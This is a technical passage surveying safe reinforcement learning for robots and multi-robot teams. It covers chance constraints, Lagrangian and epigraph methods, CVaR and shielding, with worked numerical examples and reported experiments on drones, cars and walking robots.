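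Luo and colleagues write that the method assumes only that the errors are bounded, which is true of the worst case. At 90%, the engineer also has to know the distribution of the errors, because the percentiles come from it. For normally distributed errors, which have no bounds, Luo and colleagues suggest cutting the distribution off at a suitable quantile.

The method was tested in simulation, with hand-written controllers that steered each robot towards its goal. In one test, six wheeled robots swapped places at up to 0.1 m/s, with disturbances of up to 0.07 m/s. An ordinary barrier filter that treated the noisy measurements as exact let two robots collide, while the probabilistic version, set to 90%, avoided collisions. The decentralised version, with a limit of 80%, also avoided collisions when there were two moving obstacles that did not cooperate, although one robot made a large detour.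 There were no collisions in 50 random trials at 90% with teams of different sizes. In another test, 11 drones flew in formation to spell the letters M, S, F and T. They stayed at least 1 m apart, as required, despite position errors of up to 0.2 m, and the average computing time was below 2 ms per robot on a laptop.

These results are much better than the formal guarantee, which covers each pair at each step. To extend it to a whole run, Luo and colleagues multiply the probabilities, assuming that the steps are independent. For one pair at 90% per step, the guaranteed probability of 100 safe steps is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. A guarantee of 90% for the run would need about 99.9% at each step. Luo and colleagues consider this too conservative for long runs and keep the limit per step. The 50 trials cannot replace a guarantee for the whole run, because even if none had a collision, a true collision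 rate of up to about 6% per run would be compatible with the result at 95% confidence.

### Training a policy to meet the limit

A filter like this one corrects commands but does not change the policy that proposes them. Chance-constrained reinforcement learning changes the training problem. The algorithm maximises the expected return subject to

P(the state is safe at every step of the run) ≥ 1 − δ.

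A limit on the probability of a collision does not fit well with the usual algorithms, which rely on sums. In these algorithms, the value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state, so a critic can learn it step by step. Whether a run stays safe throughout is a single yes or no, which is not a sum of rewards and gives little information about which action to change.

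In *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021) estimate the probability of staying safe by simulating 4,096 runs in each training round and calculating the share p that stay safe. The shortfall from the required probability, 1 − δ, is Δ = 1 − δ − p. Training then improves a weighted combination of return and safety, where λ sets the weight on safety.

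Older methods set λ in two ways. The penalty method makes it proportional to the present shortfall. A small factor then leaves the policy permanently below the target, and a large one makes it swing between too cautious and too risky. The Lagrangian method adds up the shortfalls of all rounds so far. This removes the permanent error, but λ tends to overshoot and oscillate. Peng and colleagues recognised these as the textbook faults of proportional and integral control, which engineers commonly combine. They do the same:

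λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I),

where I is the running sum of the shortfalls, which cannot fall below zero, and K_P and K_I are constants.

Strict limits also keep the policy far too cautious long after it has become safe. An unsafe policy at the start of training makes the sum I grow quickly. Once the policy is safe in every run, a target of 99.9% gives a shortfall Δ of −0.001, so I takes a thousand rounds to fall by 1. Peng and colleagues therefore stop I from growing while Δ is above 20 percentage points, and slow its growth between 5 and 20 points.

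Peng and colleagues tested the combined method on a simulated car that earns reward for driving fast and close behind another car whose speed varies randomly. The first car had to stay more than 2 m behind for four seconds, with a probability of 90% in one test and 99.9% in another. The combined method met both targets. The penalty method missed both with each of the two weights tested. The Lagrangian method largely met them but oscillated at 90%, and it earned less reward than the combined method. When Peng and colleagues varied the constants for the 90% target, the average share of safe runs after training ranged from 88.2% to 91.6%, so a trained policy can fall slightly short of the required probability. At 99.9%, it is also hard to measure precisely whether a policy meets the target, because a policy exactly at the limit would have about four violations in 4,096 runs, give or take two.

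The method also worked on a real wheeled robot that had to pass one moving obstacle. The policy was trained in simulation with a target of a 99% probability of avoiding collisions over ten seconds. It avoided a collision in all five scenarios, including two in which the experimenters steered the obstacle to block or hit the robot. The obstacle transmitted its current motion to the robot, which made the task easier. Five encounters are too few to test whether the policy meets the 99% target.

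### Limiting the risk of each action during training

Pfrommer and colleagues check every action while the policy is learning. The policy proposes a normal distribution over actions, and a "safety guide" uses a model of the robot to plan several steps ahead. The guide looks for the distribution closest to the proposed one that keeps the probability of leaving the safe set below ε at every planned step. The probability that the robot ends the plan outside a region where it can stay safe indefinitely must also be below ε. Training penalises the policy for each correction, so that it learns to propose safe actions itself. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that an optimal policy under this penalty is safe without the guide. Removing the guide would save computing time on the finished robot.

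The guarantee for training limits the expected number of unsafe states over T steps to at most εT. With ε at 0.1%, this allows an average of a thousand unsafe states in a million steps. In an experiment with a simulated quadrotor, Pfrommer and colleagues made the safe set slightly smaller than necessary and had no violations in a million steps. But they assume known linear dynamics without disturbances, so the only randomness comes from the policy's choice of action. Their safe set also has flat boundaries, which suit the walls of a room but can't exactly describe the positions at least r from a teammate, because those positions form the outside of a circle.

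Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, need no model of the robot. Neural networks learn from experience how safe each state is and how an action changes that. Let Ψ be the probability that the robot stays safe from now on. The method limits how fast Ψ may fall:

E[Ψ(next state)] − Ψ(present state) ≥ −F(Ψ(present state) − (1 − α)),

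where α is the permitted risk and F a concave function with F(p) ≤ p. Take the simplest choice, F(p) = p, and a requirement of 99%. A robot at 99.5% may take an action that costs it up to half a percentage point. A robot at 98% must choose one that is expected to gain at least a full point. If the proposed action fails the test, the algorithm adjusts it in small steps until it passes.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a four-legged robot in simulation, and on a robot arm and a humanoid both in simulation and in the real world. They report almost no violations during training in simulation. In the two real tasks, they report 65% fewer violations and a 30% higher success rate than with existing methods. The weak point is the learned estimate of Ψ, which is least reliable early in training and in rare situations, where an accurate estimate matters most.

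### Whole-run limits in 2026

A policy can meet a joint chance constraint in a way its designer did not intend. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, simulate a delivery robot that must reach its target safely with a probability of 60% while using as little energy as possible. Under the standard formulation, the robot sometimes gives up on the delivery, because a failed trip uses little energy, and takes a long, safe route on the other trips. The failures lower its average energy use, and the constraint allows them with a probability of up to 40%.

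The remedy is to count only the cost of safe runs. This removes the robot's incentive to fail on purpose, and in 1,000 simulated runs the average cost of a successful delivery fell from 21.8 to 19.7. To calculate such a policy, Schmid and colleagues add to the state the cost accumulated so far and a marker for whether the robot has already been unsafe. An algorithm can then work backwards from the last step. If the cost of unsafe runs also counted, a fleet of drones that saves energy under a 1% limit would have the same incentive to use its allowed failures on the missions that need the most energy.

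Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, also enlarge the state, but with a remaining safety budget. For a drone, it might be the number of seconds it may spend close to another aircraft. Let q(s, b, k) be the probability of overspending when the drone is in state s with budget b at step k. It follows from the probabilities one step later:

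q(s, b, k) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b − w, k + 1), summed over all next states s′,

where a is the action that the policy chooses and w is what it takes from the budget. At the end of the run, q is 1 if the budget is overspent and 0 otherwise. Because the transition probabilities P come from samples, the calculation uses the least favourable values that are still compatible with the data. With high probability, the result is then at least as large as the true risk. The same samples serve for every policy, so the algorithm does not have to test each candidate separately. If it cannot certify any policy, it reports that instead of returning an unsafe one.

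Lu and Yi prove that the number of samples grows in proportion to

|S| · |A| · [ 1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1 / ((1 − γ)ρ²) ],

apart from logarithmic factors, and that no method of this kind can need substantially fewer. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor and ε the permitted loss of return. The margin ρ is the distance between the limit and the risk of the policy that serves as the standard of comparison. With a limit of 1%, ρ has to be below 0.01, so 1/ρ² is above 10,000.

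The practical test used a battery in a simulated power grid with a 15% limit on overload. With 5,000 samples for each combination of state and action, the algorithm found the best policy in all 60 trials. A competing method that limited the expected cost returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples. With perfect knowledge of the grid, however, the expected-cost limit reduced the return by only 0.2%, so the main benefit of the exact chance constraint in this case was that it needed fewer samples. The theory assumes a finite number of states, few possible next states for each, and a planner that can solve the resulting optimisation problem.

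Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) deployed policies on physical robots in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Each training update changes the policy in the direction that improves the reward fastest, adjusted as little as possible to keep the estimated violation within its limit. If the first policy is safe, the violation stays below a bound throughout training with high probability. The bound depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of simulated runs.

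The theory covers a limit on the probability of any violation during a run. In practice, this limit tended to stall learning, possibly because its yes-or-no signal is sparse. The experiments therefore used a substitute that adds up over time, limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to δ. This also limits the probability of one or more unsafe steps to at most δ, but it can be very strict. If a typical violation lasts 20 steps, a limit of 1% allows a violation in only 1 of every 2,000 runs.

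Discounting works in the opposite direction, because late violations count for less. Mestres and colleagues give a formula for the effect. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a run of 500 steps, a nominal limit of 1% guarantees only about 30%. They show how to tighten the limit to compensate, but this leads to more cautious behavior.

Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to fly between targets among moving obstacles, all in simulation. The policies violated the safety limits much less often than ordinary reinforcement learning with comparable rewards. For squatting, a penalty with a well-chosen weight did about as well, but the right weight depended on the task and was hard to know beforehand. The real drone then avoided two approaching obstacles without further training. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments do not meet all the conditions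 of the proofs, including the number of simulated runs. By their formula, estimating a violation probability to within one percentage point at every one of 1,000 updates, with 95% confidence overall, would take about 226,000 runs per update. Another condition, for the gradient, becomes stricter as the number of parameters in the network grows.

### What stands in the way of a team version

All six of these learning methods train a single agent, and any other moving objects are obstacles rather than teammates that learn at the same time. Ghaemi and colleagues list chance constraints, variance and CVaR among the risk measures that researchers have used in Markov games, and describe the work on risk in multi-agent learning as sparse compared with that on single agents.

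A central training algorithm could estimate the joint probability without risk allocation by counting the simulated runs in which any pair of robots collides. At a 1% limit, about 41 runs in a batch of 4,096 would include a collision, enough for a rough estimate. But the training signal for the whole team would then be only whether each run had a collision, not which robot should have yielded. Separate limits for each pair would give a more specific signal, but at 0.022% a pair would collide less than once per batch on average.

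The methods that enlarge the state are limited by the size of the joint problem. In the roundabout, 80 numbers describe the 16 cars, so a grid with ten values for each number would have 10⁸⁰ joint states. Lu and Yi's formula for the number of samples also includes a factor equal to the number of joint actions, which is 43 million even with three choices per car.

After training, each robot has only its own observations, so it cannot calculate the joint risk. It needs either messages from its teammates or a fixed share of the allowed risk. If the teammates keep learning, a previously sufficient share may no longer be enough. A joint limit also does not specify how the risk is divided among the robots, so a team of ten could meet a 1% limit even if the two that always use the narrowest passage bore all of the risk.

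The pairwise certificates of Luo and colleagues avoid several of these problems, because each robot can enforce its part of the limit on whatever command a learned policy proposes. They leave the combination with reinforcement learning to future work, and it would still limit the risk only for each pair at each step. With ten robots, 100 steps and a 1% limit for each pair at each step, the individual risks add up to far more than 100%, so their sum doesn't bound the probability of a collision during the run.

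## Training a team under a cost limit

Most safe multi-agent training limits an average cost instead of a probability. Costs add up over time steps just as rewards do, so a second critic can learn to predict them the way the first predicts rewards.

The training algorithm looks for the joint policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sᵗ, Aᵗ)] subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ C(sᵗ, Aᵗ)] ≤ d.

Here R is the team's reward, C is the cost (for example, 1 for each collision) and d is the budget. Researchers call a Markov game with costs and budgets a constrained Markov game.

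### A penalty that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method turns the two requirements into a single score:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then chooses the multiplier λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can make L as low as it likes by raising λ. If the policy is under budget, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the return J(π). The policy with the highest L against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return within the budget.

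In practice, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It first improves the policy for a fixed λ, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of λ per collision. It then measures the average cost Ĵ_C over a batch of episodes (complete runs in the simulator) and corrects the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (Ĵ_C − d)).

Suppose the budget is 0.01 collisions per episode, the step size η is 10, and there is no discounting. If the team has 0.03 collisions per episode, the multiplier λ rises by 10 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.2. If λ was 1.0, it becomes 1.2, so each collision now cancels out 1.2 units of reward. If the rate later drops to 0.005, λ falls by 0.05 per round. The designer chooses the budget, which has a physical meaning, and the algorithm finds the penalty.

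The measured collision rate is noisy when collisions are rare. A rate of 0.03 in a batch of 100 episodes means three collisions. A team exactly on budget would have three or more in about 8% of such batches, and λ would then rise by at least 0.2 even though the team's true rate is within the limit.

A more serious problem is that the policy takes time to respond to a new multiplier. Suppose each unit of λ eventually lowers the collision rate by 0.01, starting from 0.03, so that λ = 2 would meet the budget exactly, but the policy needs ten rounds to respond. Starting from zero, λ rises by 0.2 per round and reaches 2 after ten rounds, while the team is still colliding as often as at the start. The multiplier therefore keeps rising, to 3.1 in round 20. About ten rounds later, the team has stopped colliding and is more cautious than the budget requires. λ then falls for too long, to about 1.5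 in round 45, and the collision rate climbs back to 0.015.

In this example the swings gradually die out. With a delay of 20 rounds they would continue indefinitely. A step size of 1 would prevent this, but λ would then need at least 100 rounds to reach 2, and the team would exceed its budget throughout that time.

*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) describes a different problem, which occurs when the budget is zero. Robot teams usually need zero violations, but the measured cost can never be below zero, so the multiplier λ can rise but never fall. λ also scales the correction that each violation makes to the policy, so the correction for a single collision is 50 times as large at λ = 50 as at λ = 1. Training can then become unstable even if the policy responds immediately.

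### Updating one agent at a time

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced two algorithms that became the standard comparisons in this field. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a later version in 2023 as *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control*. In the paper's constrained Markov game, all agents share one reward, but each has its own costs and budgets. An agent's costs depend on the joint state and its own action. Other agents' actions affect those costs only by changing later states, so if one car pulls out in front of another, the second car incurs a cost only when the two meet.

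The first algorithm, Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO), updates the agents one after another because simultaneous updates can conflict. For example, two cars at a roundabout entry might each sometimes go and sometimes wait. If both updates were calculated at once, going more often might seem better for each car, assuming the other car's policy stayed the same. Both would then go more often and collide. MACPO instead calculates the second car's update from the first car's new policy, which makes waiting the better choice for the second car.

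An identity about advantages makes this precise. The advantage of a joint action is the extra return it brings compared with the team's average behaviour in that state. For any order of the agents,

A(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(s, a₁, …, aₙ),

where each term is what one agent's action adds, given the actions of the agents before it. If each agent in turn chooses a policy that makes its own term positive on average, the team's total is positive too.

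Costs need a separate argument, because each agent estimates the change in its cost from its own new policy and ignores changes by the others. Gu and colleagues bound the resulting error:

new cost of agent i ≤ old cost + estimated change + νᵢ · Σ D(h), summed over all agents h.

D(h) is the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between agent h's old and new policies in any state. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. The factor νᵢ is 4γ · max|Aᵢ| / (1 − γ)², where max|Aᵢ| is the largest absolute value of the advantage for agent i's cost.

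In the theoretical version of MACPO, each agent may choose only policies that keep this bound within its budget. Gu and colleagues prove that the team's return then never falls from one round to the next and that every round's policy meets all the budgets. The full guarantee applies only if the initial policy is within budget, although the algorithm can also start from an unsafe one. Because the guarantee covers expected costs, a team that meets its budgets can still have collisions in individual runs.

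The bound allows only very small changes. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, νᵢ is 39,600. If an agent is 0.01 below its budget and the expected change in its own cost is zero, the divergences of all agents must sum to no more than 0.01 / 39,600, or about 0.00000025. For one agent with normally distributed actions, that lets the mean shift by at most 0.07% of a standard deviation. Learning at this pace would take too long to be practical.

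The practical algorithm therefore replaces the bound with approximations. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the update in compact form. Agent i looks for the change Δθᵢ in its network's parameters that maximises

gᵢᵀΔθᵢ subject to cᵢ + bᵢᵀΔθᵢ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔθᵢᵀHᵢΔθᵢ ≤ δ.

The gradients gᵢ and bᵢ describe approximately how the return and the cost change with small changes in the parameters, and cᵢ is the amount by which the agent's cost exceeds its limit. The second constraint limits the step size, using a matrix Hᵢ to approximate the average KL divergence over sampled states instead of the maximum over all states.

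If an agent exceeds its cost limit by 0.02, its next update must be predicted to reduce the cost by at least 0.02. If no update of the permitted size can do that, the agent ignores reward for one round and makes an update that only lowers the cost. The algorithm also tests each update and shortens it if the test fails. According to *SafeDiSTL* (2026), practical updates do not guarantee that every run meets the constraint, because of sampling error, the local approximations and the limited number of tests.

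The second algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, gives each agent a multiplier for each of its costs. It subtracts the weighted costs from the advantage, then updates the agents one after another, as the first algorithm does, using the same clipped update as ordinary MAPPO. This avoids the matrix Hᵢ, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. In their 2022 review, Gu and colleagues describe MAPPO-Lagrangian as quicker on most difficult tasks and easy to implement, but say it has no hard safety guarantee.

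To test the algorithms, Gu, Kuba and colleagues built what they describe as the first public benchmarks for safe multi-agent learning. In most of the tasks, each agent controls some of the joints of a single simulated walking robot. In one task, two agents control three joints each to move a running robot forward without hitting obstacles. In another, agents jointly control robot arms that insert a peg into a hole.

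Both algorithms started from unsafe policies and soon brought costs down to almost zero, while three methods without constraints kept violating the limits. MACPO lowered its costs more steadily. MAPPO-Lagrangian was less exact early in training but generally earned more reward, and it outperformed unconstrained MAPPO on the four-legged robot. No method earned more reward than HAPPO, which also updates agents one at a time but has no cost limit. The experiments used five random seeds per task and showed that the approach could work on difficult control problems. But the agents in the walking tasks share a body and avoid walls, so those tasks did not include collisions between separate robots.

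Zhang and colleagues later found that the official MAPPO-Lagrangian code updates the multiplier λ with a step size of only 10⁻⁷. At that rate, the excess of 0.02 in the earlier example would raise λ by 0.002 in a million updates. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the starting value of λ, which the designer has to choose like any fixed penalty. When Zhang and colleagues raised the step size to 0.003, the smallest value at which training did not ignore the constraint, the method did worse than any other in their simple navigation tasks with three agents.

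### Replacing the multiplier with a bound

The epigraph form avoids the multiplier altogether. It describes the task by a cost to be minimised, such as the distance to the goals, which is the same as maximising a return. Let T(π) be this total task cost and H(π) the worst safety violation by any agent at any time step, which is negative if the whole team keeps a margin throughout. The epigraph method looks for the smallest bound z on the task cost for which some policy achieves

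max{ H(π), T(π) − z } ≤ 0.

Both terms must be zero or less, so the policy is safe at every step and its task cost is at most z. (In mathematics, the epigraph of a function is the set of points on or above its graph.)

For example, suppose a drone team can either hurry, with a task cost of 10 and a safety violation of 0.2, or wait, with a task cost of 14 and a safety margin of 0.1. With a limit of z = 12, hurrying scores max{0.2, −2} = 0.2 and waiting scores max{−0.1, 2} = 2. Even the lower score is above zero, so no safe policy achieves a task cost of 12. With z = 14, waiting scores max{−0.1, 0} = 0, which meets the requirement of a score no higher than zero. The search ends at z = 14, and the team waits.

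Because z is subtracted rather than multiplied, a large z does not enlarge the policy updates. The safety requirement is also stricter than a cost budget, because H(π) ≤ 0 allows no collision at any time step.

Def-MARL, by Zhang and colleagues, applies this to teams. Each training run begins with a random cost bound z, and each step's task cost is subtracted from it. A single network learns how to act for any remaining bound. After training, each agent uses its own safety critic to search for the smallest bound zᵢ at which the critic predicts no violation. The critic needs only local observations and messages from neighbours. The team should then use the largest of these bounds, because the agent in the most difficult position needs the largest bound to stay safe.

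Zhang and colleagues prove that this local search gives the same answer as a central one, provided that different values of z lead to different task costs. In their main experiments, each agent used its own zᵢ without sharing it. This departs from the proof but made little difference in six tasks with three agents. In one task, 97.9% of agents stayed safe without sharing and 96.9% with it.

A learned safety critic makes mistakes, so the agents also require a margin in its predictions. In a task where three agents form a line, 93.4% of agents stayed safe without a margin and 100% with the largest margin tested. That margin raised the task cost by about a quarter.

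Across eight simulated tasks, Def-MARL matched the safety of the most cautious alternatives and the task performance of the most aggressive ones, using the same settings for every task. The alternatives' results depended heavily on their penalty weights. In a task where three agents had to pass through a corridor and cover three goals, agents trained with a small penalty left one behind because that reduced the total penalty, while those trained with a large penalty ignored the goals entirely.

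GPU memory limited training to 16 agents, but policies trained with 8 also worked in much larger groups at the same density. In groups of 512, 99.5% of agents stayed safe. That still leaves two or three agents with a violation in an average run, so few runs would be free of violations.

Zhang and colleagues then flew Crazyflies, which are small research quadcopters. Three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and together cover a set of goals. The comparison methods used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans several steps ahead using a model of the drones.

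| Method | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Def-MARL | 16 |
| Central planner | 0 |
| Central planner with assigned goals | 14 |
| Separate planners with assigned goals | 10 |

The Def-MARL drones learned to cross one at a time. The central planner often sent only the nearest drone through. Drones with separate planners sometimes came too close to each other because each assumed the others would keep a constant velocity. Seven drones with Def-MARL also succeeded from all nine starting arrangements.

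In a second test, two drones had to keep a moving target in view around obstacles. The Def-MARL drones waited on opposite sides of an obstacle and took turns watching the target. They lost sight of it for 86 time steps on average, compared with 206 for the central planner and 251 for the separate planners. Def-MARL and the central planner had no violations in 16 runs, while the separate planners had violations in nine.

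In both tests, a violation meant entering another drone's safety radius, which was larger than the drone itself. With no violations in sixteen runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as 17% per run, at 95% confidence. Zhang and colleagues did not test other learning methods on the drones, so the evidence for an advantage over Lagrangian training comes only from simulation. Their theory assumes exact motion and no communication delays, and its safety guarantee requires an optimal policy and value function, which training only approximates.

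### Two epigraph methods from 2026

Def-MARL has to search for a new bound at every step while the team is moving. *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moves this search into training. It also lets the time between decisions vary, as it does when messages or sensor readings arrive irregularly.

The EPI method uses one critic to predict the future task cost and another to predict the worst future violation. If the second critic predicts no violation, the best z equals the predicted task cost. If it predicts a violation, no z satisfies the condition, and the method uses a preset maximum. The policy does not depend on z, so the agents don't need to search for z after training. The critics learn partly from simulated runs and partly from a differential equation that the true values must satisfy. The epigraph form helps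 because an ordinary value function jumps where a collision becomes unavoidable, and neural networks approximate such jumps poorly.

In a task where two agents each had to reach a target, z was still at its maximum after 1,000 training episodes because the critic kept predicting violations. After 12,000 episodes, the critic predicted no violations in parts of the run, and after 23,000 it predicted none in the whole run. Wang and colleagues tested EPI on six navigation and pursuit tasks with two or three agents and on the simulated walking robots. They counted an episode as a violation if the constraint was broken even once. They compared EPI with five other methods, including MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and an earlier epigraph method, and found that EPI had nearly the lowest task cost and violation rate in every scenario. In one formation task, MACPO made agents retreat into corners instead of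 going to their targets.

When Wang and colleagues set the bound z too low, violations increased sharply while the task cost improved only slightly, and setting it too high reduced violations but raised the task cost. Random disturbances with a variance of 0.1 had little effect, but variances of 0.5 and 1.0 led to unstable or failed policies because the method does not model uncertainty. Wang and colleagues ran all of these tests in simulation.

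*Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the epigraph form to a connected car. Only one car learns. It receives the positions of the surrounding vehicles by radio and has to follow a given path at a given speed without hitting them. Here z bounds the total tracking error.

To measure safety, the controller calculates the factor by which the rectangle around the car could grow before it touched an obstacle. A factor below 1 means the car and the obstacle already overlap. During training, the controller counts any factor below 1.05 as a violation, to allow for errors. An ordinary solver took 5 seconds to do 65,536 of these calculations, and a new geometric method took 1 second. On the car's computer, the search for z takes about 2.5 milliseconds and running the policy takes 0.2 milliseconds, compared with a control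 interval of 50 milliseconds.

Yang and colleagues compared the controller with two Lagrangian methods and a controller that doesn't use learning. They ran six vehicle-in-the-loop tests, in which vehicle hardware is connected to simulated traffic. The scenarios included lane changes, overtaking and intersections, with initial speeds of 60 or 80 km/h.

| Controller | Scenarios without a violation | Mean tracking cost |
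|---|---|---|
| Epigraph method | 6 of 6 | 4.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 of 6 | 4.9 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | 4 of 6 | 10.0 |
| No learning | 4 of 6 | 8.0 |

The averages make PPO-Lagrangian look better than it is, because a car that drives straight through an obstacle can follow its path very closely. In one overtaking scenario, however, PPO-Lagrangian was safe, kept slightly more distance than the epigraph method, and had less than half the tracking cost.

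The size of the Lagrangian policies' updates fluctuated strongly, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the growing multiplier. Starting λ at values between 4 and 6 changed the tracking cost of PPO-Lagrangian but did not make it much safer. Varying the maximum z from 10 to 30 barely affected the epigraph method. But each method had only one training run and one test per scenario, so chance could explain some of the differences. The tests also did not include radio delays or lost messages.

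### Training against the worst outcomes

A team can stay within a limit on the mean and still have rare disasters, so some methods train on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes. RMIX (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) does this for teams that share a reward.

In RMIX, each agent's network predicts a distribution of possible returns for each action instead of only the mean. Suppose entering a roundabout now brings a return of 10 in 95% of cases and −50 in the other 5%, while waiting always brings 6. Entering has the higher mean (7 versus 6). But over the worst 10% of cases, entering averages (−50 + 10) / 2 = −20, so an agent that maximises this worst-case average waits.

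During training, RMIX uses another network to combine the agents' CVaR values into one team value, which never falls when one agent's value rises. After training, each agent can therefore choose its own best action, and together these choices maximise the team value. RMIX also adjusts the fraction of worst cases used to compute CVaR during a run.

The combined value is a learned score, and nothing guarantees that it equals the CVaR of the team's actual return. RMIX makes the team more cautious but does not keep the risk below a stated limit. Qiu and colleagues tested it in the video game StarCraft II, where losing a unit is much less serious than crashing a drone.

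RMIX trains the team centrally, whereas in *Risk-Aware Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Maruf, Niu and colleagues let the agents learn CVaR values over a communication network. Each agent sees only its own costs. At every update, it corrects its estimates with the cost it just observed and moves them towards its neighbours' estimates. Maruf and colleagues prove that the agents' estimates converge to each other. The method stores a separate value for each combination of state and action, which is possible only for small problems.

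Eldeeb and colleagues train drones to collect sensor data. They optimise CVaR using only recorded data, so no drone has to take risks to learn. Their critics predict quantiles of the return, and training lowers the estimates for actions that are rare in the recordings. Without this correction, a policy could rely on an untried manoeuvre because the data contain no example of it failing.

### A limit for the team or for each member

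CVaR does not help when one agent carries most of the risk and the cost sums collisions over the whole team. Suppose ten drones may average at most 0.01 collisions per drone per episode. Nine fly in the open and average 0.001 each. The tenth flies back and forth through a narrow doorway and averages 0.091, about one collision every 11 episodes. The team average is (9 × 0.001 + 0.091) / 10 = 0.01, exactly on budget, so a shared multiplier would not change.

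Training with a shared multiplier λ tends to concentrate collisions in the places where risking them raises return the most. Each collision carries a penalty of λ, so another collision improves the training objective wherever it brings more than λ in extra return. If hurrying raises return most in a doorway, the team will use most of its collision allowance there.

Giving each agent its own budget, as Gu, Kuba and colleagues do in their game, corrects this. With a budget of 0.01 for each drone and the same step size of 10, the tenth drone's multiplier rises by 0.81 in the next round, while the other nine multipliers fall by 0.09 or stay at zero. Def-MARL also avoids averaging, by using the worst violation by any agent as its safety term.

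When each drone has a separate budget, a crash between two drones counts against both, so ten budgets of 0.01 collisions per episode allow the team up to 0.05 such crashes per episode. If the drones swap roles at random, each flies through the doorway in one episode out of ten and averages 0.01 collisions per episode. This meets all ten budgets, even though whichever drone has the doorway role still averages 0.091 collisions per episode in that role. To limit that risk, the designer has to set the budget for the role instead of the drone.

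## Shields that block unsafe joint actions

A shield checks every joint action before the robots carry it out, whereas a cost budget limits only an average. The shield uses a discrete model of the team and its surroundings to identify joint actions that could break a safety rule, and it blocks or replaces them. Researchers first used shields in reinforcement learning with single agents. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) adapted them to teams.

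### From a safety rule to a shield

The example is a corridor of six cells in a row, with a blue robot in cell 3 and an orange robot in cell 4. At each step, each robot can stay or move one cell left or right, which makes nine joint actions. A robot earns a reward when it reaches either end of the corridor.

The engineer starts by writing the safety rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It adds operators such as □ ("always") to the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). Let d be the blue robot's cell number minus the orange robot's, here −1. With the blue robot's action written first, the rule is

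□ ¬( d = 0 ∨ ( d = −1 ∧ ( (stay, left) ∨ (right, left) ∨ (right, stay) ) ) ),

plus a mirror-image clause for d = 1. The robots must never share a cell, and two neighbours must not take any of the three listed joint actions. The rule has to mention (right, left) separately because the robots would drive through each other and swap places, so d would jump from −1 to 1 without ever being 0.

A program then translates the rule into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads the run one step at a time. This rule needs only two states, "no violation so far" and "violated", but other rules need more. For example, if a robot carrying a load must stay out of the charging area until it puts the load down, the automaton also has to record whether the robot is carrying a load.

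A second automaton serves as a coarse model of the environment. In the corridor, it only tracks how each joint action changes d. For example, if the robots are two cells apart and both move towards each other, d goes from −2 to 0. The model can leave out everything irrelevant to the rule, so the robots still have to learn the rest of their task. For a search and rescue mission, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest building such a model from low-resolution satellite images.

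The two automata define a game between the environment and the team. At each step, the environment produces an observation, and the team then chooses a joint action. The team wins if it never reaches an unsafe state. The environment may make any move that the model allows, however improbable, so a winning strategy must keep the team safe against all of them.

The winning region is the set of states from which the team can stay safe forever. An algorithm finds it by starting with all safe states and repeatedly removing any state where, for some possible observation from the environment, no joint action is guaranteed to keep the team in the remaining set. It stops when there are no more states to remove. In the corridor, it removes nothing because both robots can always stay where they are.

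Momentum changes this. Suppose a moving robot rolls one more cell after it brakes, and the orange robot has stopped in cell 6, at the end of the corridor. If the blue robot arrives in cell 5 still moving, the robots will collide on the next step whatever the team does, so the algorithm removes that state from the winning region. If the blue robot is moving in cell 4, it can still brake and stop in cell 5. That state remains in the winning region, but the shield allows only braking there.

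The finished shield allows any joint action that keeps the team in the winning region. Otherwise, it substitutes a joint action that does so while changing as few robots' actions as possible. For example, if the blue robot proposes to stay and the orange robot proposes to move left, the shield outputs (stay, stay). The orange robot, whose action was changed, receives a penalty of 1 so that it learns not to propose that move. Changing the fewest actions is not always the gentlest correction. If both robots try to move towards each other, the shield could stop both, but reversing one so that both drive in the same direction changes fewer actions.

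If the team starts in the winning region, every joint action the shield allows keeps it there, whatever the policy proposes. This proves that the rule holds, even during training. But the rule doesn't require the robots to finish their task. If the blue robot had to reach cell 6 and the orange robot cell 1, they could stand face to face forever without breaking the rule.

### Why one shield for the whole team does not scale

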